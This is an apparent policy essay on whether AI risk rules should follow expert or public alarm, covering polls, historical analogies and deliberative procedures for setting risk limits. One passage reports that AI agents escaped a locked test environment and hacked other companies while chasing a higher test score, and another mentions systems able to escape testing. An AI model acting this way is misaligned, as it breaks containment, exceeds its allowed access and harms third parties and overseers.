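The ban on reporting about internal models is probably the most serious limit. A company's most capable systems are often unreleased, and VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their strongest internal models can't be released safely. The ban also makes a report of no serious problems less reassuring. Suppose an evaluator has a 60 percent chance of finding a serious problem if the risk is high and a 10 percent chance if it is low. If the evaluator can publish everything, a report of no serious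 problems should lower a legislator's estimate of the chance that the risk is high from 10 percent to 4.7 percent. If half of the problems would involve models that the evaluator can't discuss, the same report should lower it only to 7.6 percent.

Better access wouldn't fix the lack of agreed methods. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make standard claims about safety that anyone could verify. If evaluators have to rely on judgement and can't show their evidence, other experts can't find their mistakes, and the public again has to choose whom to trust.

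A government could give evaluators a legal right to enter an AI company and require them to send an unredacted report to a regulator. That would protect commercial and security secrets without letting the company choose what officials see. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic aims to suggest by 15 December 2026 how governments could help such evaluators, including who would pay them, what they could see and how they would stay independent. Since Anthropic would be one of the companies examined, legislators should also ask the evaluators and their critics for proposals.

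## When experts are more alarmed than the public

In the long dispute over nuclear power, the experts were the relaxed side. Most reactor engineers thought the risk was small and much of the public didn't, so deferring to experts meant looser rules and deferring to the public meant stricter ones. Where experts are the more worried group, each principle recommends the reverse:

| | Public more alarmed than experts | Experts more alarmed than public |
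|---|---|---|
| Follow the experts | Looser rules | Stricter rules |
| Follow the public | Stricter rules | Looser rules |

Suppose a government forbids any technology with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster this century. If experts put the chance at 0.1 percent and the public puts it at 5 percent, a regulator who follows the experts permits the technology. If experts put it at 5 percent and the public at 0.1 percent, the same regulator forbids it.

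The table simplifies the democratic view. Under that view, people who misjudge the size of a risk haven't thereby agreed to take it. The case for looser rules is much clearer when people know what the experts fear and choose to go ahead anyway.

### Whether people keep their principle

A 2014 Pew survey compared the views of American adults with those of members of the country's largest general scientific society. The scientists were more likely to favor building nuclear plants (65 percent against 45 percent) and much more likely to say that humans are the main cause of climate change (87 percent against 50 percent). Someone who thinks policy should follow scientists ought to support nuclear power and worry about climate change. In American politics, though, the strongest supporters of nuclear power have tended to be among the least worried about the climate.

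An experiment by Dan Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman, published in 2011, suggests how people avoid noticing this. They showed people a fictional scientist with excellent qualifications and varied what the scientist concluded about climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns. People were much more likely to call the scientist a trustworthy expert when the conclusion suited their own cultural group. Most people can therefore believe that they always listen to experts, because they don't count scientists they disagree with as experts.

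Some advocates apply their principle consistently. Sunstein, who thought the public overreacted to toxic waste, has also supported strong measures against climate change and thinks they may be reasonable for AI. Shrader-Frechette is harder to classify because her version of the democratic view requires free and informed consent, so people who accept a danger because they know little about it haven't authorised it. But if the public can refuse a risk without being informed about it, and only its approval has to be informed, the principle favours caution whichever group is more alarmed. This may be justified, as it is in medicine, but it means the principle doesn't always follow public opinion.

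### Whether AI fits the pattern

Whether experts are more alarmed about AI than the public depends on what pollsters ask and whom they count as experts. Experts who work on catastrophic risk, at least, give AI risk a higher priority than the public does. But experts are not more concerned about AI in general, and they don't want stricter rules than the public does. The evidence on the probability of extinction is too poor to show which group is more alarmed about it.

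The public is more worried than experts about AI in general. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a Pew report (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), found that 51 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the increased use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of AI experts. The experts were 1,013 authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences. Pew didn't weight their answers, so their results represent only the people who replied. It surveyed both groups in 2024, before the warnings of 2026.

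The question was also about daily life, which may have little to do with catastrophe. The public was much more worried than the experts about job losses (56 versus 25 percent) and the loss of human connection (57 versus 37 percent). The experts were slightly more worried about AI giving people inaccurate information (70 versus 66 percent).

Polls in autumn 2026 asked about catastrophe more directly. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73 percent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, with 38 percent very concerned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found earlier that month that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac's 73 percent can't be compared with experts' probabilities, because someone who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 could reasonably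 be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, as the poll worded it.

Pollsters have had trouble getting meaningful probabilities from the public. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. It estimated a mean of 26 percent and a median of 15 percent for the whole population, though the most common answer was about 1 percent. The median is three times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in a survey four months later, but below the 25 percent that AI safety leaders gave in 2026.

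But when Rethink Priorities earlier used a verbal scale, it estimated that 66 percent of Americans thought extinction from AI was "not at all likely". If people took both questions literally, that contradicts the finding that half put the chance at 15 percent or more. The Existential Risk Observatory found that many respondents would give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they didn't see AI as an existential risk at all. Regulators therefore shouldn't rely on any of these percentages.

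The Observatory therefore prefers an open question, which asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It then counts how many mention AI. The share rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 12 percent in April 2023, 15 percent in April 2024 and 24 percent in its latest survey. That survey had 300 respondents, so sampling error alone could put the last figure off by about 5 points, but the rise is too large to be chance. About three-quarters of respondents still left AI out, though some of them may think AI is dangerous but less so than nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid.

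Other evidence suggests that extinction is a low priority for most people. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 percent were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about autonomous AI agents. Of the six message themes Trippenbach and colleagues tested, extinction was the least effective. People who work on catastrophic AI risk usually rank loss of control at or near the top of their concerns, so on this measure they are more alarmed than the public, though many other AI researchers are not.

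The public wants AI regulated at least as strictly as experts do. In Pew's 2024 surveys, about six in ten adults and 56 percent of experts worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. In September 2026, 86 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Asked about pace, 77 percent wanted companies either to slow down (47 percent) or to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety (30 percent). In a 2026 survey of AI researchers, which worded its question differently, more than half favoured slowing or stopping.

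Less demanding questions give similar results. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) found that 59 percent wanted strict regulation because of the risks and 25 percent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. In a March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 74 percent said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier. These polls rarely mention the drawbacks of strict rules, so support might fall if they included one, such as slower progress on cancer drugs.

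### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman paused OpenAI's training after the incident and later said developers might have to pace themselves to give society time to adapt.

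A week after the disclosure, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. They warned of a real risk that automated AI research would advance AI capabilities faster than people could understand or control the systems, and wrote that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatures.

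The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. As Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, this means preparing for a future slowdown rather than starting one now. He also reads the letter as showing that many employees are terrified. Some surely are, but someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is only 1 percent could also sign it.

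Amodei went further in September and called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay from the end of November, proposed legislation with these elements:

- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing
- independent evaluators inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
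- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

Amodei opposes a general pause and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. That is a fair objection to treating one number as the risk of AI, but someone still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. His position is also less strict than that of many Americans, since the 30 percent who would stop AI development until its safety can be evaluated want more than a 90-day wait.

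President Donald Trump was much less alarmed than either group. On 14 September, the Associated Press reported that he had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". His tone then changed somewhat. He announced an AI task force in October, and Reuters reported in early November that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

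His administration had already restricted individual models. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The administration acted with few published rules, and was evidently willing to block a release that worried it without saying how much risk was too much.

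In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) describes legislation in Congress as largely stalled but expects this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) writes that Amodei's proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Critics such as David Sacks see them as regulatory capture.

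Most American adults think AI is moving too fast, so the main disagreement in the United States is not between frightened experts and a relaxed public. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from late September in which 64 percent of adults gave that answer, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found 63 percent in February, so this view was already common before the summer's warnings. Deferring to either the signatories or the polls would require the federal government to do more than it has so far.

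Trump's defenders can reply that his election carries more authority than a poll, which is a serious point if democratic authority comes from elections. But voters choose a president for many reasons, and only 31 percent in the AP-NORC poll approved of how Trump was handling AI, while 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. Trump's main argument, competition with China, also has limited support. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

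This level of agreement may not last. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a September poll in which 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If AI starts to produce cures or large pay rises, much of the public could become less cautious than the experts who fear losing control of AI. A legislature would do well to decide now how it would respond to such a split.

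### Arguments for following the more alarmed experts

One argument for listening to experts who say AI is dangerous is that a government that relied on experts when they said reactors were safe should be consistent. This is a fair criticism of politicians who quote scientists only when they are reassuring. But deference makes most sense where experts can learn from their mistakes, and nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. A government could therefore consistently defer to engineers about reactors but not to researchers about AI. It would also have to stop deferring to reassuring AI experts, whose estimates have no better record. The size of the danger would then be unknown, which is a poor reason for looser rules.

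Another argument is that consent to a risk is valid only if people have been informed about the danger, as in medicine. A public that is relaxed about AI hasn't accepted the risk if it doesn't know what the people building AI are afraid of.

This argument was strong in 2022, when very few people connected AI with extinction. It is weaker now that the warnings are front-page news, because people can hear a warning and disbelieve it without being uninformed. A patient can understand a surgeon's fear, think it exaggerated and still consent. To be informed, people need to know roughly what experts fear, why, and how much experts disagree. A pollster could tell half of a sample the range of expert estimates, then ask everyone whether they would permit the technology. If the half who heard the range approved much less often, the other half's approval would be poor evidence of consent. The information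 would have to include the sceptics' views, since people who hear only one side tend to move towards it.

Even an informed public might have no right to accept some risks. People may choose to climb mountains, but they may not make that choice for their neighbours' children. For the same reason, an electorate has a weaker claim to accept a global risk on behalf of foreigners than to refuse it.

People abroad don't necessarily want more caution. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with only 16 percent of South Koreans. Many people in poorer countries may also have more to gain from cheap medical advice and tutoring. And nobody abroad chose the alarmed experts as representatives. The argument is a reason not to let one relaxed country take a risk for everyone, but it doesn't give the experts any authority of their own.

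The main objection to following alarmed experts is that they may be a self-selected group. People who fear that AI will kill everyone are more likely to make a career of preventing it, so a survey of AI safety specialists will find a lot of fear even if the risk is small. A petition has the same problem. If 20,000 people could have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the 1,324 who did are fewer than 7 percent, and nobody knows how many of the rest disagreed and how many were busy or cautious about their jobs.

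Selection can also make experts seem less alarmed, because people who are excited about AI are more likely to study it and speak at conferences. This may help to explain why so few of Pew's experts were mainly concerned. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), a chapter of the same report, 60 percent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of those at private companies. A government should ask how people came to be in any group it consults. The signatories of the July letter are harder to dismiss than most, because they work for rival companies and many chose to build AI rather than warn about it.

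Even the democratic view may sometimes recommend deferring to experts. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asked Americans who should decide how AI develops. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. A campaign group's poll deserves some caution, but if people want scientists to have a large role, a government can't respect their wishes while ignoring scientists.

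### Recombinant DNA

Some biologists were alarmed about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, before the public was. In July 1974, when the technique had harmed nobody and most people had never heard of it, the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with it. They worried, for instance, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

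In February 1975, about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California. The scientists agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research and to match precautions to each experiment's estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The most dangerous experiments would stay off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines along these lines in June 1976.

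The public then became more worried than the biologists, who were growing more confident. Harvard's plan for a new containment laboratory alarmed the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, and that July the city council called for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and set up a review board of local citizens. It included a nurse, a structural engineer and a heating-oil dealer, but no molecular biologist. After months of hearings with scientists on both sides, the board unanimously recommended in January 1977 that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some added safeguards. The board also wrote that the pursuit of knowledge can't justify exposing the public to risk unless informed citizens are willing to accept it.

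Later evidence suggested that the danger was much smaller than Berg's group had feared. In one set of experiments, government scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and found that the bacteria were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed no special precautions. In 1982, American regulators approved human insulin made by modified bacteria.

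The alarmed experts were therefore probably wrong, but following them did little harm, because the moratorium lasted only about seven months and led to rules officials could loosen as evidence came in. A permanent ban would have done medicine serious harm. Cambridge also shows that lay people who start out alarmed can come to accept a risk once they have studied it and have some control over its conditions.

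AI developers would find it harder to do what the biologists did at Asilomar. A few laboratories did most of the early recombinant DNA work, with public money and little commercial competition, whereas frontier AI developers have investors and rivals. The biologists could also test the danger in a sealed room with weakened bacteria, while some AI dangers may appear only in systems capable enough to escape a test environment. Asilomar's organisers made agreement easier by leaving out deliberate misuse and most ethical questions, but misuse is a large part of what both experts and the public fear from AI.

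### Where climate change differs

Climate change is the best-known case in which experts are more alarmed than much of the public, and people who want stricter AI rules sometimes cite it. Someone who tells others to trust climate scientists can't consistently dismiss expert warnings about AI merely because they are alarming.

AI experts agree with one another much less than climate scientists do. In 2021, Mark Lynas and colleagues estimated that more than 99 percent of peer-reviewed climate papers accept that humans are causing global warming. Climate scientists can check their models against more than a century of temperature records, and a citizen who denies that humans are warming the planet is contradicting measurements. AI experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ by a factor of 100 or more, so some of them agree with citizens who think extinction from AI is very unlikely.

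Climate damage also mostly grows with each additional tonne of carbon, so a government that acts ten years late will suffer more harm but can still limit further damage. A government that loses control of an AI system might not be able to correct its mistake. Deferring to experts is easier on climate because the evidence is better, but the chance of an irreversible error is a reason to act on weaker evidence about AI.

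### Letting the more cautious party prevail

A government could avoid choosing between the principles by letting a technology go ahead only if both experts and the public find its risk tolerable. When they disagree, the technology is blocked whichever group is more alarmed, so nobody can switch principles to get a preferred result. A later government can also lift a block more easily than it can undo an approval.

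The cost is that two groups with a veto will block more good technologies than one. Imagine 100 new technologies, of which 95 are safe and five are dangerous. Experts wrongly object to 10 percent of the safe ones and fail to object to 30 percent of the dangerous ones. The public does worse, with error rates of 20 and 40 percent, and the two groups' errors are independent. The average results would be:

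| Who can refuse | Safe technologies blocked | Dangerous technologies allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| Public only | 19 | 2 |
| Either group | 26.6 | 0.6 |

Compared with relying on experts alone, the double veto blocks 0.9 more dangerous technologies and 17.1 more safe ones, or 19 safe ones for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile only if a dangerous technology does at least 19 times as much harm as a safe one does good. The second veto would easily be worthwhile for a technology that could kill a billion people, but not for most shop chatbots. If the two groups tend to make the same mistakes, the second veto blocks fewer additional technologies of both kinds.

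When the more cautious side prevails, the lost benefits can include lives. This probably happened in Germany, which decided in 2011 to close its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in Japan. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures led to about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly because coal plants ran more and polluted the air.

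The German case also shows that it can be unclear which choice is cautious. Slowing AI might reduce the chance of losing control of it, but might also delay a defence against a pandemic or, as Trump argues, give China an advantage. A rule that always favours refusal ignores any risk of catastrophe from refusal itself.

A temporary veto keeps much of the protection of a permanent one and gives up far less benefit. Suppose each technology would be useful for 40 years and a veto lasts one year, long enough for tests to identify half of the dangerous ones. Delaying 17.1 safe technologies by a year loses as much benefit as blocking about 0.43 of them permanently (17.1/40), and the tests would stop 0.45 dangerous ones. The policy is now worthwhile if a dangerous technology does roughly as much harm as a safe one does good, or more.

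The rule is therefore easiest to defend when the possible harm is very large and irreversible, the refusal expires unless renewed, and the cautious side must say in advance what evidence would change its mind. The 1974 moratorium came close, since it was temporary and led directly to a meeting that replaced it. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days is also a temporary veto, but it would protect people only if evaluators could learn enough in that time and the government could extend it when they found a problem.

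## Procedures that divide the decision between experts and citizens

When experts and the public each have a veto, both groups must judge the whole question of whether a technology should go ahead. A government could instead give each group the part it is better placed to judge. Experts would estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and citizens would decide how much of that risk to tolerate.

The idea is appealing because it seems to answer both Sunstein's worry about public mistakes and Shrader-Frechette's worry about consent. Experts would estimate the probabilities, and citizens would decide how much risk to accept. Citizens wouldn't need to understand machine learning to do this, just as passengers can say how safe flying should be without understanding jet engines. It would also be clearer whether responsibility for a bad outcome lay with experts who got the estimate wrong or with citizens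 who accepted a risk knowing its size.

### Where facts and values mix

The division works only if experts can produce an estimate without making value judgements along the way, and they mostly can't.

Some of these judgements depend on how officials frame the question. Experts asked whether a model is safe to release will compare releasing it with not releasing it. If officials ask when to release it, the experts will compare several dates, and may find that six months of testing would remove most of the danger. Citizens could reasonably reject the model after seeing the first comparison but accept a later release after seeing the second.

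Experts also have to choose which harm to measure. Kunreuther and Slovic (1996) point out in *Science, Values, and Risk* that this is hard even when everyone agrees to count deaths. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths in American coal mines fell sharply per ton of coal but rose slightly per miner. Both figures are correct, but a mining company might prefer the first and a miner's family the second.

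Even when citizens set the risk limit, an analyst can decide whether a model meets it by reporting only one summary of an uncertain estimate. Suppose an analyst is 90 percent sure that a model's yearly risk is 1 in 10 million, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The most likely value is 1 in 10 million, while the average is about 1 in 100,000. If the citizens' limit is 1 in a million, the most likely value is a tenth of the limit and the average is about ten times the limit.

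### Alternating analysis and deliberation

The best-known response to this problem is *Understanding Risk* (Stern and Fineberg, 1996), a report by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The committee thought experts and citizens should work together at every stage instead of each doing a separate job. It distinguished analysis, which uses systematic methods to answer factual questions, from deliberation, in which people discuss an issue and try to persuade each other. Each should inform the other at every step. For a frontier model, the process might go like this:

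1. Officials, experts and affected people agree on the problem. Citizens may say that they care about losing control of AI even if nobody dies, and experts explain how that could happen.
2. They design the process, including who takes part and how disputes will end.
3. They choose the options and outcomes to study. Citizens might propose a limited release, and experts would check whether a company could enforce one.
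4. Experts gather evidence and make estimates, while the other participants question their assumptions. If the two sides can't agree on an assumption, the experts calculate the risk both ways.
5. Everyone helps to prepare a summary of what is known, uncertain and disputed. If it doesn't answer the participants' questions, they return to an earlier step.

*Understanding Risk* argues that many conflicts start with judgements that analysts made early without hearing from the people affected. Those judgements are much harder to challenge after the numbers come out, because the analysts may have to start again.

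This is a good answer to the problem of hidden values, but it doesn't say who should make the final decision. The committee aimed to inform decisions, which officials still make. It also had in mind disputes such as those over waste site cleanup, where officials can find the affected people and invite them. A risk of extinction affects everyone, so someone has to choose a small group to speak for the rest. *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation*, one of the report's chapters, describes a procedure that comes closer to solving this problem. Interest groups list their concerns, experts judge how each option performs on them, and randomly selected citizens weigh the results.

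### Comparing the procedures

Governments have several ways to involve people who aren't officials:

| Procedure | Who takes part | What they are told | What they decide | Must anyone act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | A sample of the public | Usually only the question | Each person's immediate answer | No |
| Notice-and-comment rulemaking | Anyone who responds | The proposed rule and the reasons for it | Nothing, though they can object or suggest changes | US agencies must consider significant comments but needn't follow them |
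| Citizens' assembly | Usually 40 to 150 people, chosen by lottery | Several days of evidence from experts and others | Recommendations that they write together | Usually not |
| Deliberative poll | Usually a few hundred people, chosen at random | Balanced briefings and answers from experts | Private answers to set questions, before and after discussion | Usually not |
| Stakeholder panel | Invited companies, unions, campaigners and academics | Briefings, on top of what they already know | Advice or a negotiated agreement | Depends on its mandate |

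Anyone can answer an open request for comment, but few people do. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) studied government requests for comment on AI in three countries. The United States received 326 responses, Australia 510 and Colombia 73, and more than half of Colombia's came from academics. Aaronson and Moreno found little sign that officials responded to what people told them.

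People who volunteer their views can also differ greatly from everyone else. The audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* chose to attend a talk on extinction, and before it began their median estimate of the risk was about 50 percent, ten times the median among AI researchers. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues for combining random selection with discussion, because ordinary polls reach a representative sample of people who mostly haven't thought about the question, while open invitations attract people who care a great deal but aren't typical.

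Many of the experts that Schuett and colleagues surveyed supported stakeholder panels. Panel members often know the subject well, but many have interests to defend, so they are better suited to challenging an estimate than to setting the public's tolerance. A deliberative poll is probably the best way to set that tolerance because it combines people's private answers into a number. In an assembly that drafts a text together, a few confident speakers can have more influence.

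All of these procedures are weak if nobody has to act on the result. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) ranks arrangements by how much power the authority gives up. The authority may treat the public's conclusions as advice, promise to follow them unless it vetoes them by a process fixed in advance, or make them binding. At a higher level, a set event, such as a company preparing to deploy a new model, automatically starts a binding process.

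Advice can still have large effects. An Irish citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 that the country replace its constitutional ban on abortion, and voters removed the ban in a referendum the next year. According to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens' Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Irish parliamentary committee has recommended a citizens' assembly on AI.

### Public exercises on AI

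The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an early attempt, in June 2023, to involve the public in AI risk. A sample of 1,000 Americans, matched to the population by age, gender, income and region, completed a sentence about what they most wanted to ensure as companies and governments tried to make AI safe. Participants could write their own endings, and they voted on pairs of endings to produce a ranking.

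The top-ranked statement said that people should understand AI fully and not rely too much on something they don't understand. A call for sufficient regulation came second of 136, and a call to get rid of regulations came last. The prompt's wording probably favored regulation, since someone who wants fewer rules has no natural way to finish a sentence about making AI safe. Six participants then discussed the results with OpenAI, which had promised to consider and respond to them. OpenAI agreed that overreliance on AI needed better evaluation, but its published response mostly described work already under way and named no decision the company would change.

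More recent exercises have given people more time and information. In November 2025, a deliberative poll on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, included 503 people from nationally representative samples in the United States and India. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Participants read briefings that outside groups had checked for balance, talked in small groups and questioned experts. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but became more open to those uses under conditions such as the agent having to get approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls the exercise an important step towards understanding the public but doesn't mention any product that changed as a result.

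French-speaking Switzerland held a citizens' assembly on AI in the same month. According to EPFL's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people, of whom 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 offered to attend for four days. The volunteers were unusually well educated, so the organisers chose 40 of them by a lottery weighted to correct for this. The assembly made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, and called for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own. The two universities that ran the assembly had no power to make the government respond.

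An exercise by Anthropic had a small but more definite effect. About 1,000 Americans helped write a set of principles in 2023, and Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one clause from them in training a model it released.

None of these exercises seems to have asked people what probability of catastrophe they would tolerate. Even surveys about extinction tend to omit this question. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people how likely extinction from AI was, how much it would affect society and whether AI progress should slow down, but not what chance of extinction they would accept.

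*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a poll of 933 Australians, 94 percent of whom expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Half wouldn't accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer. The other half either accepted that risk or were unsure, so at least 44 percent of respondents wanted aviation's level of safety but didn't reject a far higher risk. They may have changed their minds when the question mentioned benefits, or they may not have noticed the conflict between their answers.

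In the same poll, 80 percent supported delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. This is easy to defend if the catastrophe would kill everyone, because a cut of 4.5 percentage points would save an expected 360 million of the 8 billion people alive today. If AI would otherwise save 20 million lives a year, as in the earlier example, a ten-year delay would lose about 200 million. Most respondents also supported a 50-year delay, which would lose a billion on the same assumptions. Some may have been thinking of future generations, but poll respondents have no chance to do this arithmetic or discuss it.

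### A design for a frontier model

A legislature could combine these methods. In the following example, all the numbers are hypothetical:

1. The legislature convenes a deliberative poll of 500 adults, chosen by lottery, and asks them about disasters in which AI kills at least a million people. The panel can add other harms, such as permanent loss of human control.
2. After hearing from experts, companies and critics, each member privately states the highest yearly probability they would tolerate from all frontier models together. The median is 1 in 100,000.
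3. Experts explain what that limit would probably block and what benefits people would lose. The members answer again, and the new median becomes the limit unless the legislature votes to reject it and gives its reasons. Suppose it is still 1 in 100,000.
4. The regulator expects ten frontier models to be in use and gives each an equal share, 1 in a million a year. Britain's aviation authority divided its ceiling for Concorde in the same way.
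5. Before each release, 20 independent experts estimate the model's yearly risk with its planned safeguards. The regulator sets aside the two highest and two lowest estimates and publishes the range of the rest.
6. If the whole range is below the limit, the company may release the model. If the whole range is above it, the company may not. If the range straddles the limit, the regulator withholds permission for 90 days while the company pays for tests that the experts choose.

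Suppose the experts' range for a new model runs from 1 in 20 million to 1 in 50,000. The limit, 1 in 1 million, falls within that range, so the release has to wait. The more worried experts say they mainly fear the model would help someone make a biological weapon. An independent laboratory tests this and finds that the safeguards work much better than those experts had expected. The top of the range falls to 1 in 2 million, and the company may release the model. If the range still included the limit after four such waits, the case would go back to the citizens' panel, which would hear the remaining arguments and decide whether to allow the release.

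This rule lets any three of the 20 experts hold up a model. The right number depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one, so the panel should choose that number along with the limit. Experts can help by reporting how sure they are. The more than 270 experts surveyed for MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* did this by giving probabilities for several levels of harm instead of one best guess.

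With AI, it is especially important to explain the consequences of a limit to the panel before it settles on one. Assuming slow AI progress, the median LEAP expert put the chance of a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity at about 1 in 6,000 a year, nearly 17 times this panel's limit. If the experts judging individual models took a similar view, the regulator would refuse or delay most new models, though the panel might want that.

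### Tiny probabilities

The most obvious objection is that few people can say whether they would tolerate a risk of 1 in 100,000 but not 1 in 10,000. When the cancer risk from arsenic was ten times larger, the law students offered much less than ten times as much to remove it. A panel's median could therefore depend on which number its members saw first.

Organisers can make the numbers easier to judge by expressing them in different ways. For example, a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a million deaths is ten expected deaths a year, or about a 1 in 1,300 chance of at least one such disaster in a 75-year lifetime. Members can compare this risk with the limits for nuclear plants and with the benefits they would give up. Organisers can also test whether the starting number influences the answers by starting half of the groups at 1 in 1,000 and half at 1 in a billion. If the two halves' medians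 differ by a factor of 100, the regulator shouldn't rely on either.

A rough answer from the panel may be enough. If the best estimate of the risk is 1 in 6,000, the risk is too high whether the panel's limit is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million. The officials and executives who currently set the tolerated level also have to judge these tiny probabilities, usually without anyone checking whether their answers are consistent.

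### Steering by organisers

Whoever writes the briefings and questions can influence the answer. In the 2023 exercise with OpenAI, the Collective Intelligence Project's staff wrote 92 of the 136 statements, though the five top-ranked statements all came from participants. The staff also removed a participant's statement that humankind shouldn't be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", because they couldn't act on it. Removing it was understandable in an exercise about how to evaluate AI models, but in a panel on risk tolerance, a similar decision would remove zero tolerance from the possible answers.

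The best protection against organisers steering the panel is to give their critics some control. A developer, a safety group and a sceptic of AI catastrophe could each have the right to add a page to the briefing, and the organisers would have to publish every statement they removed. The legislature could also pay two organisations to run separate panels on the same question. If the two panels reached similar limits, steering by one organiser would be unlikely to explain the result.

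Comparing participants with a control group can also show that deliberation changed people's minds, but not whether the briefing was fair. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, which concerned Colorado's AI law, compared 202 participants from across the United States with a control group of 273.

### The pace of development

Cambridge's citizens' board took months to reach a verdict on recombinant DNA, and developers can release several new AI models in that time. The Swiss participants wrote that AI was developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics".

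The design avoids most of this problem because the citizens don't assess each model. They set a limit that could last for several years, and only the experts' estimate has to keep up with releases. The legislature could require a new panel every two years, or earlier if experts identified a kind of catastrophe that the last panel hadn't considered. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that a stakeholder assembly recommended a standing citizens' assembly for the UK, which would save the time it takes to set up a new one.

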